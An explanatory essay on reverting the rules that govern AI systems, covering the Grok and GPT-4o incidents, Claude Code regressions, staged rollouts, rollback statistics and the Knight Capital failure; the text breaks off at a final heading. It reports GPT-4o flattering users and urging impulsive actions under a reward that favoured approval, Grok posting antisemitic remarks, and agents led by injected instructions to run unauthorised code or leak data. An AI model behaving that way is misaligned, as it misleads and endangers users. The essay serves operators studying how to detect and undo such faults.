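# Rolling back the rules that govern AI systems: when reverting helps, when it harms, and what a fail-safe state can do

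## Which rules govern an AI system, and what it means to revert one

Companies that run AI systems keep changing the rules that govern them. They rewrite a chatbot's instructions, retrain its model, adjust its filters and give it new tools, mostly while people are using it. When a change turns out badly, they sometimes go back to an earlier version, which is a standard remedy in software. But an AI system's rules sit in several places, and reverting those in one place can leave the others unchanged.

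Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, the company xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. According to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X*, one of the new lines was an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and invoking Hitler. xAI reverted that rule by deleting the line, but eWeek reported that it kept another disputed instruction, to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased.

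It is less clear whether the deletion fixed the problem, because the line that outsiders saw removed may have been only part of the cause. In the apology that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprinted, xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream" of the bot. It said the update was active for 16 hours and that deprecated code in it had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* described the fault as an outdated instruction that had slipped into the prompt.

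A governing rule is anything an operator sets to constrain or direct an AI system: trained behaviour, a system prompt, a filter, a permission, a routing choice or a default setting. A rollback, or reversion, replaces the current rule with an earlier version. Repairing forward means replacing a faulty rule with a new, corrected version.

xAI has done both. In May 2025 someone altered Grok's prompt without authorisation, Grok began to bring up "white genocide", and xAI restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reported. That was a rollback. The July deletion probably was not, strictly speaking. If the two disputed lines arrived together, a prompt with one of them and without the other was a text that xAI had never run before, so it came with no track record.

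An operator can return a system to its last verified version or to a fail-safe state. The last verified version is the most recent one that passed stated tests under stated conditions, which may not be the one that was running yesterday. A fail-safe state is a restricted mode, chosen in advance, that a system enters when its operator cannot trust the normal rules. Taking a chatbot offline, as xAI briefly did with Grok, would count as a fail-safe state only if the operator had chosen that response beforehand.

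### The layers

The outermost layer is a written policy that sets out how a developer's models should behave. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI dates its revisions and keeps the source in a public repository, which it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The 18 August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers, among other changes, new guidance on how assistants should handle false premises. Anyone with the right access could restore the July text in a minute.

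Restoring an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec would not by itself change models that have already been trained. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says its main audience is human. Staff use it to decide which answers to reward in training and which examples to include. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and later edits to the document do not change those weights. An operator can also paste policy text into the prompt at run time, but the text then works as a prompt. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of current models, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind a revision. The same lag applies to a revision that restores old wording.

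If OpenAI restored an old version of its Model Spec, GPT-4o's compliance score would probably rise even though its answers stayed the same. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, graded OpenAI's models on 596 prompts against the newer Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They expected part of that gap because OpenAI had changed the Spec after training the older models.

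OpenAI encountered a similar gap when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins increasingly often. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that users could select, and OpenAI had trained its models to adopt it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to that training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell.

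GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and similar creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. During training, the habit had grown almost as fast in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and it describes a loop in which a model's own outputs are reused as training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the mentions. OpenAI had withdrawn the rule from the product, but the rule's effect remained in the weights. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one could persist in the same way.

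Reverting the weights means replacing the whole model. OpenAI tests many training adjustments separately and then combines them into one update, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). There is no simple way to remove a single adjustment from the finished weights, so the operator has to switch users to an older saved copy, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025.

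The remaining layers sit around the model. Filters screen incoming requests and outgoing answers. Tool permissions limit what an agent (a model that acts through software as well as writing text) may do with email, files or payments. Routing determines which model answers a request, and defaults set things such as how long it reasons. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places these controls at different points of an agent's work, with input filters where the agent takes in information, permission gates and sandboxes where it acts, and logs throughout. An operator can revert any one of these layers alone if it knows which one went wrong.

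| Layer | What the operator keeps as a version | How the operator reverts it | Roughly how fast it acts | What reverting cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A dated text | Republishes the earlier text | Minutes for the document; no effect on a finished model | Whatever a model learned while the newer text guided its training |
| Trained weights | A saved copy of the whole model | Sends traffic to the older copy | About a day for GPT-4o; far longer if no good copy exists | Answers already given; training data that the faulty model generated |
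| System prompt | A text file, ideally tied to one model | Restores the earlier file | Minutes to hours | Published output; habits in the weights |
| Input and output filters | Lists of allowed and blocked requests, thresholds, and the classifier that applies them | Reactivates the earlier configuration | Minutes to hours, if the lists are separate from the serving code | Harmful requests already let through; legitimate ones already refused |
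| Tool permissions | A list of tools, scopes and credentials | Restores the earlier list and revokes credentials issued since | The next tool call, if the system checks permissions at every call | Messages sent, payments made, files deleted |
| Routing and defaults | A settings file | Resets the value | New requests within minutes; open sessions may keep the old value | Work that users did under the worse setting |

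The figure for weights comes from an operator's published timing. The other speeds are estimates based on how each layer works, and a large service may well be slower.

The table also assumes that the operator runs the model itself. A developer that releases open weights, files that anyone can download and run, no longer controls every copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for its own open models, warns that attackers could retrain them to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. The developer can publish a corrected model or take down the download page, but neither changes the copies people already have. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that copies spread quickly, and that thousands of "uncensored" variants of open models are already available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share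 models. The developer also loses control of the outer layers, because whoever runs a copy chooses its prompt, filters and tools, so the document is the only rule the developer can still revert for those copies.

### What a versioned rule looks like

People can restore an old rule only if they have kept it intact, which is easy to get wrong when several people edit its text. A filter at the ride-hailing company Uber is a good model of how to keep rules intact. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter, which checks each request to a customer-facing agent, and each of the agent's replies, against a description of the agent's job. The description consists of four plain-language lists: what users may ask, what they may not ask, what the agent may say in reply, and what it may not say. A language model reads the lists and outputs either "allow" or "block".

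On the team's own benchmark, one round of rewording the list of allowed requests and replies, with no change to the classifier, cut the share of wrongly approved messages from 9.9% to 4.7%. A similar edit could presumably do as much harm, so Uber never edits the live rule.

The editable lists, which Pal and colleagues call a persona, are separate from the policy that the system enforces. When staff apply a persona to an agent, the system copies its four lists into a deployment snapshot, and later edits to the persona do not change that snapshot. To change a persona that is in use, staff clone it and edit the clone. The edited clone must then meet preset thresholds on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of real traffic. An independent human reviewer must also approve it.

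The candidate snapshot then runs in shadow mode, where it evaluates live traffic without affecting anyone, before enforcing its decisions on a limited scale and finally taking over. The snapshot doesn't change between stages, so the version that goes live is the one that passed. If the candidate fails before enforcement, Uber has nothing to roll back because the active policy never changed. If it fails during the limited rollout, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot. Snapshots are distributed as configuration, so none of this requires redeploying the software that serves the model. Pal and colleagues don't report how long a restoration takes.

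The central blocklist looks like a weaker part of the design. Uber maintains this list of known attack patterns in addition to the four lists, and every agent's policy refers to it rather than containing a copy, so a pattern added once takes effect everywhere. Unless the snapshot also freezes the shared list, restoring last month's policy combines last month's four lists with today's blocklist. The restored policy is then partly new, and nobody has tested that combination. There is a decent argument for accepting this, since few operators would want a rollback to remove protection against an attack they have since learned to block.

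### The rule is back, but are its effects gone?

"We have rolled it back" can mean that the old rule is in force again or that the consequences of the new one are gone. People often assume the second when only the first is true. Editing Grok's prompt did not remove the posts it had already made, so xAI had to delete them separately. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported xAI's promise to do so, and Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reported the deletions the next morning. The deletions removed only the copies on X, and The Decoder's coverage includes a screenshot of one of the posts.

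A claim that a rule was removed may apply to only one model. xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. When Grok 4 launched, its prompt again allowed such statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* noted.

Confirming that the old rule is back requires different evidence from tracing the faulty version's effects. For the first, an operator can check which version is producing live decisions. Uber's system records the policy version with every decision, so staff can also search the record for everything the faulty version decided. But for privacy reasons, Uber's routine metrics leave out the text of requests and replies, and the company keeps only samples, for a limited time. It could therefore count the customers it wrongly turned away without being able to read what most of them had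 asked.

Agents widen the gap between reverting a rule and reversing its effects. Qi and colleagues compare what happens when an attacker slips hostile instructions into a chatbot's input and into an agent's. The chatbot may produce misleading text, while the agent may run unauthorised code, leak data or take some other irreversible step. Restoring the old permissions prevents further steps of this kind, but the operator can only offset those already taken through compensating actions, such as refunds.

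### Verified for what?

A rule is verified in combination with a particular model, set of tools and kind of use, although the phrase "last verified version" suggests that the rule alone was verified. Pal and colleagues tried several classifiers on the same test requests for one Uber agent. The model they chose approved 99 to 100% of legitimate requests, while the smallest alternative approved between 49 and 67%. A policy that passed its tests with the chosen model would have rejected a third or more of legitimate requests with the smallest one.

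Prompts also become outdated as models change. According to an industry analyst's note, *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (Ashley, 2026), Anthropic cut the system prompt of its coding assistant Claude Code by more than 80% for its Claude 5 models and reported no measurable loss on its internal coding tests. Most of the old text was apparently there for older models. If Anthropic restored the long prompt under a new model, it would be using a prompt that had been verified for a different model.

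Tests also cover only what their designers thought to include. Anthropic admitted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that an earlier line in the Claude Code prompt, which limited the length of answers, passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Guo and Wolfe's prompts are limited to text and mostly to everyday requests, so a high score on them is weak evidence about an agent under attack. Uber's filter is also limited, since it reads only the request and the final reply, not the steps in between. If Uber gave one of its agents a new payment tool, the old snapshot could pass all its old tests without any of them checking what the agent did with the money before it replied.

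## How a rollback is carried out, and how long it takes

When tests miss a fault, users tend to find it, and the operator has to undo a change that is already live. Someone has to detect the fault, and someone with authority has to decide to revert. The operator then chooses an earlier version, switches traffic to it and verifies that the old rule is in force. Meanwhile, the operator can try to limit the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of this process, with dates, for GPT-4o in April 2025 and for Claude Code in March and April 2026. In both cases, switching took less time than noticing the fault and deciding what to do about it.

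### GPT-4o, April 2025

After an update, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users by excessively praising whatever they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer users give a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

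Most of the evidence before release favoured the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that these users preferred the new version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

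The dissent came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tests new versions by talking to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found HH too eager to validate the user and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. By either account, OpenAI gave its good numbers more weight than its testers' unease. It had no launch test for sycophancy, though one might have settled the matter.

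OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It then monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving.

Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm while it prepared to roll back the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the text from before and after the change. OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison first blamed the old instruction for the problem, but later added that OpenAI had confirmed it was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The fault was in the weights, so restoring an earlier prompt would probably have done little.

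OpenAI restored the previous update, known as GG and released in late March, which had problems of its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG can hardly have been a verified version with respect to sycophancy, since OpenAI had no deployment test for it.

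The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours. OpenAI said it needed the time to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment. It did not describe the mechanics, but they are fairly easy to guess. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Serving them takes many machines, and each has to load the older model before it can answer. If OpenAI had redirected all the traffic at once, the machines that were ready could have been overloaded. It moved free users first. On Tuesday, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), Altman announced that the rollback was complete for them and still under way for paying subscribers.

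By 2 May, OpenAI could state that GPT-4o traffic was using the previous version. It was harder to establish whether that version flattered people less, and OpenAI was only then adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.

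### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Resetting a default or deleting a line from a prompt takes far less work than replacing a model, but two of Anthropic's three faulty changes to Claude Code stayed in place much longer than the GPT-4o update did.

| Change | In force | Days | Where it took effect | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Reverted it |
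| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sessions on the same models that had been idle for over an hour | Repaired forward |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Reverted it |

The change to reasoning effort lasted 34 days mainly because Anthropic took so long to decide to reverse it. Anthropic had lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a new selector, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the old default only after more customers objected.

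The clearing of old reasoning was a bug, and in this case the delay came from finding it. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it discarded the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

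The problems looked like random variation because each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. From 26 March to 7 April the lower default and the memory bug were both active, and a user might have met either, both or neither. When Anthropic restored the default on 7 April, the bug remained for three more days, so some users would have seen no improvement. After 10 April none of the three faults was active until Anthropic added the new prompt line on 16 April. Complaints that come and go like this are hard to trace to any one release. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but it found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

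It found the faulty prompt line through ablation, which means removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests to measure its effect. The line was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. The 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a fluke less likely. Ablation can miss a faulty line if another line does the same damage, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the score barely moves.

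Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt, and to continue the ablations. More of its staff will use the same build as the public. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a "soak period", a period of limited use before wider release, and a gradual rollout. On 23 April, Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers. This compensating action was particularly apt for the memory bug, which Anthropic believes had been using up those limits.

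The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* draws on Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm the dates or the 3%. It adds that when users think a model has become worse, the cause is often a change in the software around it, and that infrastructure faults caused an earlier round of complaints about Claude.

### What each hour costs

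The harm that a faulty change does before the operator has removed it depends on how often the change causes harm, how much of the traffic it reaches and how long it lasts. The operator can add this up over the time taken to detect the fault, decide on a response and switch:

**harm = r × h × (s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃)**

Here *r* is the number of requests per hour and *h* is the harm rate, the share of requests that go wrong under the new rule but would not have under the old one. Each *t* is the length of a phase in hours, and each *s* is the average share of traffic on the new rule during that phase.

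An imaginary service handles a million requests an hour and succeeds on 70% of them. A change cuts that to 67%, so *h* is 0.03. The operator has released the change to everyone and follows a timetable roughly like OpenAI's: 48 hours to detect the fault, 12 to decide and 24 to switch. If traffic moves back at a steady pace, an average of half is still exposed during the switch, so those 24 hours count as 12. The total is 48 + 12 + 12, or 72 hours of full exposure, which causes 2.16 million extra failures.

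If the change had reached only 1% of traffic and every phase had taken just as long, there would have been 21,600 extra failures. The number would probably be lower, because the other 99% of traffic would still be on the old version, so the operator would have little to reload and could switch within minutes.

A stopgap like OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt lowers the harm rate *h* while the slower work continues. If the operator in the full release had halved *h* as soon as it detected the fault, it would have prevented 360,000 of the 2.16 million failures. That reduction is worthwhile, but two thirds of the failures happened before the operator detected the fault, and no stopgap could have begun until then.

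The formula treats all failures as equal and independent, which suits failed web requests better than conversations. A chatbot may do more harm by flattering one person four days in a row than by flattering four people once each. Google's *Canarying Releases* sets out a similar calculation for ordinary software and warns that the calculation leaves out events such as data leaks. A leak can expose all the data even if it occurs in only 1% of traffic.

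### How many results it takes to see a fault

Success rates wobble by chance, so an operator that sees 67% where it expected 70% can't tell at once whether anything is wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall to 67% (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of results it needs from each version:

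**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary under each version. A common shortcut uses the variation at 70% for both versions and gives about 3,660. An operator that compares a 1% stage with all the remaining traffic needs only about 1,950 results from the new version, because the old version's rate is then known almost exactly.

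Small faults take many results to find because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table applies the formula to the same imaginary service, with the change at a 1% stage. In this example, the operator learns whether an answer was good for one request in a hundred, because most users never rate anything. That leaves 100 usable results an hour from the new version.

| Success rate falls from 70% to | Results needed per version | Time to collect them at a 1% stage | Extra failures by then |
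|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | About 1 hour | 1,800 |
| 60% | 350 | 3.5 hours | 3,500 |
| 67% | 3,760 | 38 hours | 11,300 |
| 69% | 33,300 | 14 days | 33,300 |

The smallest fault in the table does the most total damage before the operator can detect it. A service with a hundredth of this traffic would need about five months to confirm the fall to 67%.

The last column would be the same at a 10% stage, because ten times the traffic produces ten times the failures per hour but also provides the evidence ten times faster. So where detection depends on counting results, a small stage reduces only the harm done after detection, while people decide what to do and machines switch back. Where the evidence takes the same time to arrive whatever the traffic, as when users take two days to complain, a small stage also limits the harm done before detection.

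Differences in test scores can also arise by chance. If Anthropic had run a 500-question test once on each of two equally good versions that pass about 70% of it, the scores would typically have differed by about three points. Operators can reduce this noise by repeating runs and by comparing the versions question by question, which removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. Ablation brings back some of the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, because each line removed adds another comparison. An operator that tests 20 harmless lines at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

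### Staged rollouts and automatic triggers

In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a small share of traffic first and expands it only if measurements stay acceptable. Engineers often call this first stage a canary. The rest of the traffic stays on the old rule and serves as the control. Software can continuously compare the two groups and revert the change if their measurements differ too much.

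Google recommends measuring each version separately. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one point, which is easy to miss. Google also advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries distort each other's measurements. It warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing the figures before and after, since usage on a Monday differs from usage at a weekend. OpenAI finished the GPT-4o rollout on a Friday, so any comparison with the previous days would have set a weekend against working days.

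Repeated checks also make an automatic trigger more likely to raise a false alarm. The 5% risk in the calculation above holds for a single check at a sample size fixed beforehand. An operator that checks ten times as results come in, and reverts the first time the difference looks significant, faces a risk of roughly 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports this problem at Netflix, where developers tried to catch faults early by repeating tests that were valid only once. The paper describes the sequential tests that replaced them, which keep the false-alarm risk below a chosen limit however often the operator checks, so the operator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A second stopping rule ends the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, so that a healthy release isn't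 delayed indefinitely.

Lindon and colleagues also argue against triggers that compare only averages. Netflix tracks how long a film takes to start, and a new version can lengthen the longest waits, mostly for people with slow connections, without changing the average. Their tests therefore compare the whole distribution of start times. The GPT-4o update arguably needed the same kind of test, since most test users liked HH and the serious risk was to a small number of vulnerable people.

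*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the better-documented trigger systems, which Microsoft built for its Azure cloud. The system forecast the normal number of faults of each kind from the previous 30 days and flagged any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then had to identify the change responsible among more than 300 deployments under way each day. A fault on a machine counted against changes the machine had already received, especially in the last hour, and in favour of changes that arrived afterwards. The system also checked whether the faults were concentrated on machines that had received the suspect change. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases determined whether the damage was serious enough to stop the rollout.

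A fast process reached a decision in about five minutes, using faults from the hour before and after each deployment. A slower process took about three hours and used 30 days of data to catch faults that built up gradually. If either process rejected a change, the deployment software halted the rollout and the responsible team received a ticket with the evidence. Engineers then had to diagnose the fault and fix or revert the change themselves.

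Microsoft reports that across more than 1,200 regional deployments of Azure's management services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. For software on the machines that host customers' work, it reports that 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms were correct and that no bad rollout caused a major outage. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update, but the team behind it insisted, from past experience, that their change had not caused the faults, and a manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team investigated and found that the update was at fault.

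A trigger like this would only partly work for AI systems. Gandalf counted crashes, reboots and failed calls, and a chatbot can flatter its users without causing any of these. A stage also has to last longer than a fault takes to appear. Claude Code's memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a check in the first five minutes could not have caught it.

An operator can still automate much of the process. At a 1% stage it can use a sensitive trigger, because a false alarm does little more than delay the release. After a full release, a false alarm may mean spending a day moving everyone back to an older model, so the operator would reasonably want stronger evidence or a human decision first. Crashes and sharp drops in quality show up within hours, even at a small stage. Detecting a drop of two or three points requires holding the release at a stage for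 days, and many smaller services will never collect enough results to detect one.

More stages would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o, because HH had already been through a small one. A limited group of users tried it in the A/B test and liked it. A trigger based on the same measurements, ratings and return visits, would have let the release go ahead. Only the testers objected, and OpenAI had given them no power to stop it.

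## What has to be restored along with the rule

Even if an operator notices a fault quickly and switches every machine back to the old rule within minutes, that rule has to work with whatever the system stored or left unfinished under the new one. Engineers call this the system's state, and it includes saved data, an agent's memory, open sessions and queued work. Switching versions doesn't change the state, and the old rule may handle it incorrectly because its designers could not know what a later version would write.

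A version is backward compatible if it correctly reads what earlier versions wrote, and forward compatible if it correctly reads what later versions write. Teams tend to notice a lack of backward compatibility early, because the upgrade fails. A rollback requires the old version to be forward compatible, which a team can easily overlook until it has to revert.

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, a guide by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, says the commonest obstacle to rolling back is a change of protocol, the convention by which one part of a system writes and another reads. If a new version compresses data before saving it, the old version can't read the result. The change can be as small as one number. Suppose two servers exchange a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds,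 servers still running the old version will start dropping healthy connections. (AWS calls a version "backwards compatible" if it can be rolled back without errors or loss of the previous version's functions, which is a different definition from the one above.)

### An agent's notes after a policy is reverted

A travel company might have an agent that answers customers and keeps notes about them. Under policy A, the agent may quote any note to the customer. This is safe because policy A also forbids the agent from saving anything meant only for staff.

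The company then wants the agent to use staff remarks, such as a suspicion of fraud. Policy B adds an "audience" field to every note, set to "customer" or "staff", and lets the agent quote only notes marked "customer". In two weeks the agent saves 40,000 notes, 3,000 of them for staff. The company then discovers an unrelated fault in policy B that lets the agent change bookings without asking for confirmation, so it reinstates policy A.

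The result depends on how the software handles a field it doesn't recognise. Strict software rejects the note, so the agent loses access to all 40,000 notes, including harmless ones about seats and meals. Tolerant software ignores the field and loads the note. Because policy A allows the agent to quote anything, it could then tell a customer that staff suspect her of fraud. The software would report no error, and policy A would still pass all its old tests, since none of the notes in those tests has an audience field.

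Tolerant software can also destroy the labels. If the agent updates a note and the software saves only the fields it recognises, the audience value disappears. When the company later releases a repaired policy B, it can no longer tell which of the updated notes were for staff.

AWS advises designing software to keep unknown fields when it saves a record, and says that a change that only adds fields then needs no further precautions. This works for ordinary data and would preserve the travel company's labels. It isn't enough for a field that restricts what an agent may do, because the old policy would have to enforce the restriction as well as keep the field.

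Notes in plain language are harder to handle because there is no format for the software to reject. Under policy B, the agent might have written "this customer can change bookings without confirming". After the rollback, that sentence still enters the model's prompt whenever the customer returns. If separate software enforces the confirmation rule, it will block any unconfirmed change. If the rule exists only in the prompt, the model gets two conflicting instructions and may follow the wrong one.

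### Readers first, then writers

Amazon avoids this problem by splitting such a change into two deployments. AWS's example is a service that changes its data storage format from XML to JSON. After the first deployment, called Prepare, every server can read both formats but still writes XML. After the second, called Activate, the servers write JSON.

The travel company could have introduced its audience field in the same way:

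| Version | Notes it can handle | Notes it writes | When reverting is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Without an audience field | Without the field | (starting point) |
| Prepare | With or without the field, which it obeys | Without the field, and none for staff | To policy A at any time, because no note has the field yet |
| Activate | With or without the field, which it obeys | With the field, including notes for staff | To Prepare at any time; to policy A only until the agent saves the first note with the field |

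The operator can revert either phase on its own, but can't safely revert both once the new format is in use. Amazon therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, to make sure it won't need the original version again, and AWS calls this wait the bake period. Even after Activate, the servers must still be able to read the old format until someone has converted every old record, a process AWS calls backfilling.

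Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. Prepare has to reach every server, because one that missed the first phase can't read what the others write in the second. The guide describes changing the protocol between huge numbers of servers for DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and checking at the end of each phase that every server had the new version. Amazon generally upgrades the readers before the writers, and reverts the writers first when rolling back.

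To check that a change can be undone, Amazon deploys it to about half of a test fleet, then to the rest, and then rolls everything back. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once. AWS describes a faulty change that passed its tests because each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. Testing an agent with an empty memory would miss problems in a similar way. A useful test would let the agent save notes under the new policy, revert the policy, and then ask questions that could lead it to reveal or act on those notes.

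Two deployments and a wait of several days are a real burden for a small change. But releasing the two changes separately would have let the travel company revert the faulty booking rule, which had nothing to do with the notes, and leave the audience field in place.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A botched software change cost it more than $460 million, and a rollback, one of its attempts to stop the damage, made things worse. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

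Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer order and sent smaller orders to trading venues until the customer's order was filled. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a count of the shares already traded to stop sending orders. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If activated, Power Peg would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

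In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. Setting the flag to "yes" would send the order to the new programme under the new code, but still activated Power Peg under the old code.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

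From about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and began sending orders continuously.

While the router was still trading, Knight's staff looked for the cause and uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was a natural step, since that code was what had changed. But flagged orders were still arriving, and those seven servers now handled the flag in the old way, so more orders activated Power Peg.

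In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss came from the missed server and how much from the rollback.

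The old version of SMARS had worked normally for a long time, presumably because nothing had been setting the flag. That record was little evidence of how it would treat flagged orders. In AWS's terms, Knight reverted the reader while the writers were still using the flag's new meaning. To roll back safely, Knight would first have had to stop flagged orders from reaching SMARS.

A new flag would probably have prevented both the original fault and the failed rollback, because it would not have triggered Power Peg in the old code. Knight could also have deleted Power Peg in a separate deployment, checked all eight servers, and only then reused the flag. The SEC suggested more modest measures: a simple double-check of the deployment, which it found could have caught the missed server, and clear guidance for Knight's technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

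No version of SMARS could cancel trades that Knight had already made, so the company was left with the unwanted positions and the cost of getting out of them. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, much smaller than its trading loss, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

### After an agent has acted

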